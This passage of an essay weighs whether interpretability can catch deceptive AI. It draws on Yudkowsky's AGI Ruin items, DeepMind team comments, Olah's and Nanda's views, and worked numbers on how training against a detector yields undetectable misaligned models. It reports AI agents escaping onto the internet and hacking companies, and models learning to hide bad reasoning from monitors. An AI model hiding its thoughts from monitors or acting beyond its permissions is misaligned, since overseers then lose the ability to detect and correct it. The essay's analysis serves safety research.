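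Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". Olah's company and DeepMind have both since shifted their focus away from fully understanding models. By 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead", in Wiblin's summary. Yudkowsky's pessimism looks right so far about full understanding.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar prediction for a different reason. He left interpretability out of a list of research problems he helped write in 2021, and in a comment on DeepMind's announcement he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks thought the research was a poor bet, while Yudkowsky thought it was worth a billion dollars but had too little time. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders fit both views, so they can't show whether more money would have helped.

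DeepMind's researchers say that full understanding still feels far out of reach and that other work looks more promising, but they do not call it impossible. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like today's language models. If so, a method that turns a misleading 0% into 8% is valuable even though nobody knows what most of the network is doing. The 1/50 to 1/5,000 estimate would then measure how far researchers are from full understanding, which developers may not need at first.

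The OpenAI essay takes the opposite view. It predicts that AGI will look very different from current models, and warns that people who don't understand why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working. This is closer to Yudkowsky's worry about superintelligence. He and Soares also doubt that better detection is enough. Another page of their supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, argues that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the warnings they already have. The pragmatic work has produced useful results with fewer resources, but mostly on problems that Yudkowsky never thought were the hard ones.

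### Could AI do the research?

The best hope of changing the growth rates is to have AI systems do interpretability research. The 9.11 demonstration already relied on a language model to describe far more neurons than people could have labelled by hand. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposes going further, with tools that would predict a model's new abilities during training.

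*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that AI systems might invent their own interpretability tools and might find an AI's mind easier to read than people do, because they may "think" in the same language. Each generation would have to check only a slightly more capable successor, so the systems doing the interpreting would improve along with the models they interpret. In the table's terms, g would rise along with h.

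It may not rise enough, because the same systems can also speed up work on capabilities. If AI labour doubles both g and h, g/h stays the same and the catch-up date does not move. The date comes closer only if g rises by a larger proportion than h, which companies could encourage by giving interpretability a larger share of the AI labour. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the broader claim that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety.

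Yudkowsky has objected to handing alignment research to AI, though mostly without singling out interpretability. In *Time* in March 2023, he wrote that OpenAI's intention to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework" should make any sensible person panic. *AGI Ruin* had given part of the reason the year before, arguing that when an AI is smarter than people in the area where they use it, they can't check its work by thinking through the consequences themselves.

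The plan OpenAI announced that July included automated interpretability. The company said it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods detected the misalignment. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that testing for interpretability could lead a model to disguise what goes on inside it.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for simple tasks such as describing neurons, because people can test a description by silencing the neuron and watching what changes. It is much stronger when a powerful AI inspects another and reports finding no dangerous plans, since people would have to trust the inspector. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (29 November 2026), tsogt argued that weaker models can interpret larger ones, because different models come to represent the world in similar ways.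 If that holds even when the gap in ability is large, developers could use an inspector too weak to be dangerous.

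## If researchers could read an AI's thoughts, would that make it safe?

Even if interpretability catches up and researchers can read a dangerous AI's thoughts, Yudkowsky doubts that this would be enough to make the AI safe. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of numbered arguments, he argues that researchers may be unable to read the thoughts that matter (items 25 and 33) and that even a correct reading may not help them build a safe system (items 26 and 27).

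In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team answered the list point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They wrote anonymously and did not speak for the company, and some rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. They also noted that respondents often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had worded it but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and that a single rating couldn't record both opinions.

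### Attention graphs and alien concepts

In item 25, Yudkowsky repeats his complaint from the 2021 chat that pictures of a model's attention don't reveal whether it is plotting to kill people. The pictures show only which earlier words the model is drawing on. A model planning a robbery and a model writing a crime novel might both draw heavily on the word "bank", so a researcher has to know what the model is doing with the word to tell them apart.

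In its comments, the DeepMind team mostly accepted this as a description of 2022. One member said the field had come further than they had expected in 2017 but was still a long way from understanding most of what happens in a network. Another thought researchers could learn much more, and was mainly unsure whether they would in time. The tools have improved since then. The direction Anthropic found for a model's awareness of being tested is much closer to what Yudkowsky was asking for than an attention graph, though it still doesn't reveal what the model plans to do.

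In item 33, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use, and calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If he is right, researchers with perfect tools could see everything inside a network and still lack the concepts to describe it. He made this claim about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as well as about future systems.

This item was among the most divisive for the DeepMind team. One member agreed, but only for highly intelligent AI. Another disagreed because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Two others found the question unclear.

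Olah's position lies between these. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long conversations with him, and Olah commented that the account was "pretty accurate". According to the post, Olah expects models to become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Better models have clearer concepts, which is why Olah found InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He guesses that this trend stops at around human-level performance, after which the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

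A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on this curve. Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped people could understand them with enough effort. Hubinger was more optimistic. He suspected that the difficulty would return only for human readers, so people working with AI assistants might keep up.

Many of the neurons that Goodfire and others described in 2026 represent quite ordinary things, which supports Olah's view over Yudkowsky's for models like GPT-3. The descriptions provide little evidence about minds well beyond human level, where Olah also expects alien concepts. Yudkowsky's October 2026 request that researchers predict an AI's inhuman thoughts in advance concerns minds at that level.

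### What to do about a bad plan

In item 26, Yudkowsky supposes that researchers can read a medium-strength AI's thoughts and find that it is planning to kill everybody, while it is still too weak to do so. He thinks this would only let humanity die "with more dignity", because even if DeepMind refused to run the system, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world two years later. He adds that knowing about the plan does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one.

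The Facebook example is about competition, and would hold even if DeepMind behaved perfectly. The rest of the argument is about engineering, because developers can find a fault without knowing how to avoid it. Yudkowsky adds elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence, and others may return after a first patch has suppressed them. If developers train a weak system not to consider a takeover, he expects the resulting local patches to break once a much smarter system is thinking very different thoughts.

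All four comments from the DeepMind team on this item begin with "mostly agree" and then add a reservation. One member accepted the literal claim but thought that being able to read such a plan would still be extremely useful. Another wrote that conclusive proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate among researchers, in the AI companies and around the world. This responds to Yudkowsky's argument about competition, which assumes that Facebook carries on. If DeepMind could show everyone what it had found, Facebook might stop, or a government might stop it.

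An incident in the summer of 2026 was a weak test of this hope. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. The leading AI companies later released stronger models. But nobody had caught those agents planning to kill people, so the incident doesn't show how the world would react to the proof the DeepMind member had in mind.

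The other two reservations concern engineering. One member hoped developers could use interpretability to oversee a system as it develops, so that a medium-strength AI with murderous plans never comes into existence. Another said that interpretability helps train a safe system if item 27 is wrong. Item 26 depends heavily on item 27, because if developers can safely use what they read to correct a system during training, reading does help them build a better one.

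### Olah's routes to safety

Well before Yudkowsky wrote his list, Olah had considered how reading an AI's thoughts could help make it safe. Hubinger describes four ways, in Olah's order of importance.

Auditing comes at the top. Developers examine a finished system with every tool they have, and if it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", the golfer's word for a free second shot, and warns that it works only while the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team practised with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. Even if an audit finds a fault, a new system trained in the same way may well have it too, which is Yudkowsky's point in item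 26.

Deliberate design answers Yudkowsky more directly. Developers would learn why their models work and use that knowledge to build the next ones, much as engineers calculate the loads on a bridge before they build it. Olah also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing.

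In the comments, Olah acknowledged that deliberate design was still far off. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, and concluded that adding neurons there might improve how the model handled it. Meanwhile, somebody else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and produced a much better model. Olah called such trial-and-error methods "formidable competitors". He also accepted that if deliberate design began to outperform them, it would speed up capabilities as well as safety, though he expected the benefits to be larger.

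Years later, a commenter on Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested a bolder version of the idea. Anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deception. Understanding a model would then lead almost directly to building a new one. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny piece of a model that it covered.

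Olah also proposed "microscope AI", a name that Cammarata coined. Developers would train a model to make predictions but never let it act. They would then read out what it had learned about the world, and people would decide how to use it. In Hubinger's example, linguists would study the knowledge of language inside Google Translate instead of asking it for translations. A microscope wouldn't need good goals the way an agent does, but Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Any company that relied on them would face the problem in Yudkowsky's Facebook example.

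The remaining route is to give a model feedback on both its answer and the reasoning behind it, much as a teacher marks a student's working. During training, developers would reward the model when the thoughts they read with their tools look good. Yudkowsky warns against this in item 27.

### Training against a detector

Yudkowsky writes that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. As he puts it, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In a passage that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his co-authors recommended feedback on a model's reasoning but also cautioned that "this may lead to the model fooling us".

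Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 100 candidate AI systems, 50 aligned and 50 misaligned. Its detector flags 90% of the misaligned systems and none of the aligned ones. The company discards the 45 flagged systems and keeps the other 55, five of which are misaligned. If it then picks one of those 55 at random, the chance that the system is misaligned is about 9%, down from 50% before the screening.

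People who favour interpretability can point out that the check has removed most of the danger. Yudkowsky could reply that the detector can't see any of the danger that remains. If the company runs the detector again on the same 55 systems, it will get 55 clean results and learn nothing. A different detector would help if it could catch misaligned systems that the first one missed. If it caught 90% of them, the chance of picking a misaligned system would fall to about 1%.

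The result also depends on how many of the candidates were misaligned to begin with. Yudkowsky thinks that current methods will very rarely produce an aligned superintelligence, so he would not start from 50 out of 100. The same detector gives very different results from other starting points:

| Misaligned systems among 100 candidates | Aligned systems left after the check | Misaligned systems left | Chance of picking a misaligned one |
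|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

In the last row, the company has a good detector and uses it properly, but will probably still release a misaligned system. So two people who agree about how accurate a detector is can still disagree completely about whether it will save anyone.

So far the company has used the detector only to decide which systems to keep. Training against the detector would change a system until it was no longer flagged. The training would reward the system equally for giving up its bad plan and for representing the plan in a way the detector misses.

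In the example of the 50 misaligned systems, the company could train the 45 flagged ones instead of throwing them away. If each round of training aligns a fifth of those still flagged, makes a tenth undetectable without changing their bad aims, and leaves the rest as they were, the detector will eventually flag nothing. By then, 30 of the 45 will be aligned and 15 will be misaligned but undetectable. Including the systems that the detector never flagged, the company will have 80 aligned systems and 20 misaligned ones.

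The chance of picking a misaligned system is now 20%. This is much lower than the original 50%, but more than twice as high as when the company discarded the systems it caught. On these numbers, discarding is safer whenever more than one in eleven of the flagged systems would end up hiding. The company can't use the detector to find out how many are hiding, because the number of flags falls to zero either way. The detector caught 90% of misaligned systems at the start, and now it catches none.

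Discarding can go wrong in a similar way. If the company keeps drawing new candidates from the same training process, the first one to pass has the same 9% chance of being misaligned, however many tries it takes. But if the company changes the training process after every failure until something passes, it is slowly training against the detector by hand, and may end up with a process that happens to produce misaligned systems the detector misses.

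Three members of the DeepMind team commented on item 27. One called it an important point to be careful about. Another mostly agreed but found the wording misleading, because Yudkowsky makes it sound as though developers will definitely get the deceptive model, when it's unclear which kind they will get. The numbers above support that criticism if many candidates are aligned to begin with, and support Yudkowsky if hardly any are. The third wasn't sure how much of a problem it would be in practice, and the team listed this among the things it might investigate by experiment.

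OpenAI found that penalising bad thoughts in a chain of thought teaches a model to hide them, as Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. This is some evidence for the effect Yudkowsky predicted, but it comes from written reasoning, where a model can leave out a thought fairly easily. Hiding a plan in its activations could be harder, because the model has to use them to carry out the plan. Developers who want to keep tools such as Anthropic's white-box monitors as an independent check have good reason not to train against them for now.

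### Where Nanda agrees with Yudkowsky

Many people think that thoughts are harder to fake than words, and so see interpretability as the way to catch a deceptive AI. They argue that such an AI can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, so the testers have to look inside it. Nanda used to believe this, and his 2025 post explains why he changed his mind. He thinks that people who make the argument see the flaws in behavioural tests clearly but overlook equally basic flaws in interpretability. Superposition and the errors in current tools rule out very confident conclusions even when a model isn't hiding anything.

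The hardest task is to prove that something is absent. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. He is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment," but says "failure to do so tells us little." Henry quotes this line in *Whatever the Odds* (2026). In the invented example, every flag is correct, but the chance of misalignment after a clean result is still between 9% and 91%, depending on how likely misalignment seemed beforehand.

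A real company would not know its detector's accuracy either. One commenter said that a deception detector from the safety lab Apollo Research was 95–99% accurate. It used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

Nanda sounds much like Yudkowsky on superintelligence. He doubts that any current line of research will lead to highly reliable safeguards, because people can't work out how a system far smarter than them might evade their plans. He sees three options: not building superintelligence, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or choosing to "roll the dice" and deploy it without reliable safeguards.

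But Nanda and Yudkowsky use different standards. Nanda suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that current methods are not on course to achieve even that. A safeguard that works 90% of the time would easily meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Nanda's. So Nanda is not conceding that Yudkowsky is right about the odds.

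They also disagree about the systems that come before superintelligence. Nanda expects some of these to be powerful enough to transform the world but much easier to evaluate and control. He writes that making them safer "would be enough to justify investment" in interpretability, even if it did nothing for superintelligence. He recommends combining interpretability with tests of behaviour. Developers could edit a model's chain of thought so that it believes it has already ruled out being in a test, or ask many copies the same questions, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. Like the additional detector in the example, these methods may catch systems that interpretability misses.

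Yudkowsky also replies to this in his list, observing that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI six months later. Nanda says in the comments that his post is only about detecting deception, not fixing it, so it doesn't address the engineering half of item 26.

The earlier systems would have to do useful work, such as finding better alignment methods or helping governments to cooperate. In 2022, the DeepMind team identified the crucial uncertainty as whether AI will become useful for such work before or after it becomes capable of advanced deception. If it becomes useful first, imperfect detectors might protect people long enough to get the work done. If deception comes first, developers could entrust the work to systems that their detectors have wrongly cleared.
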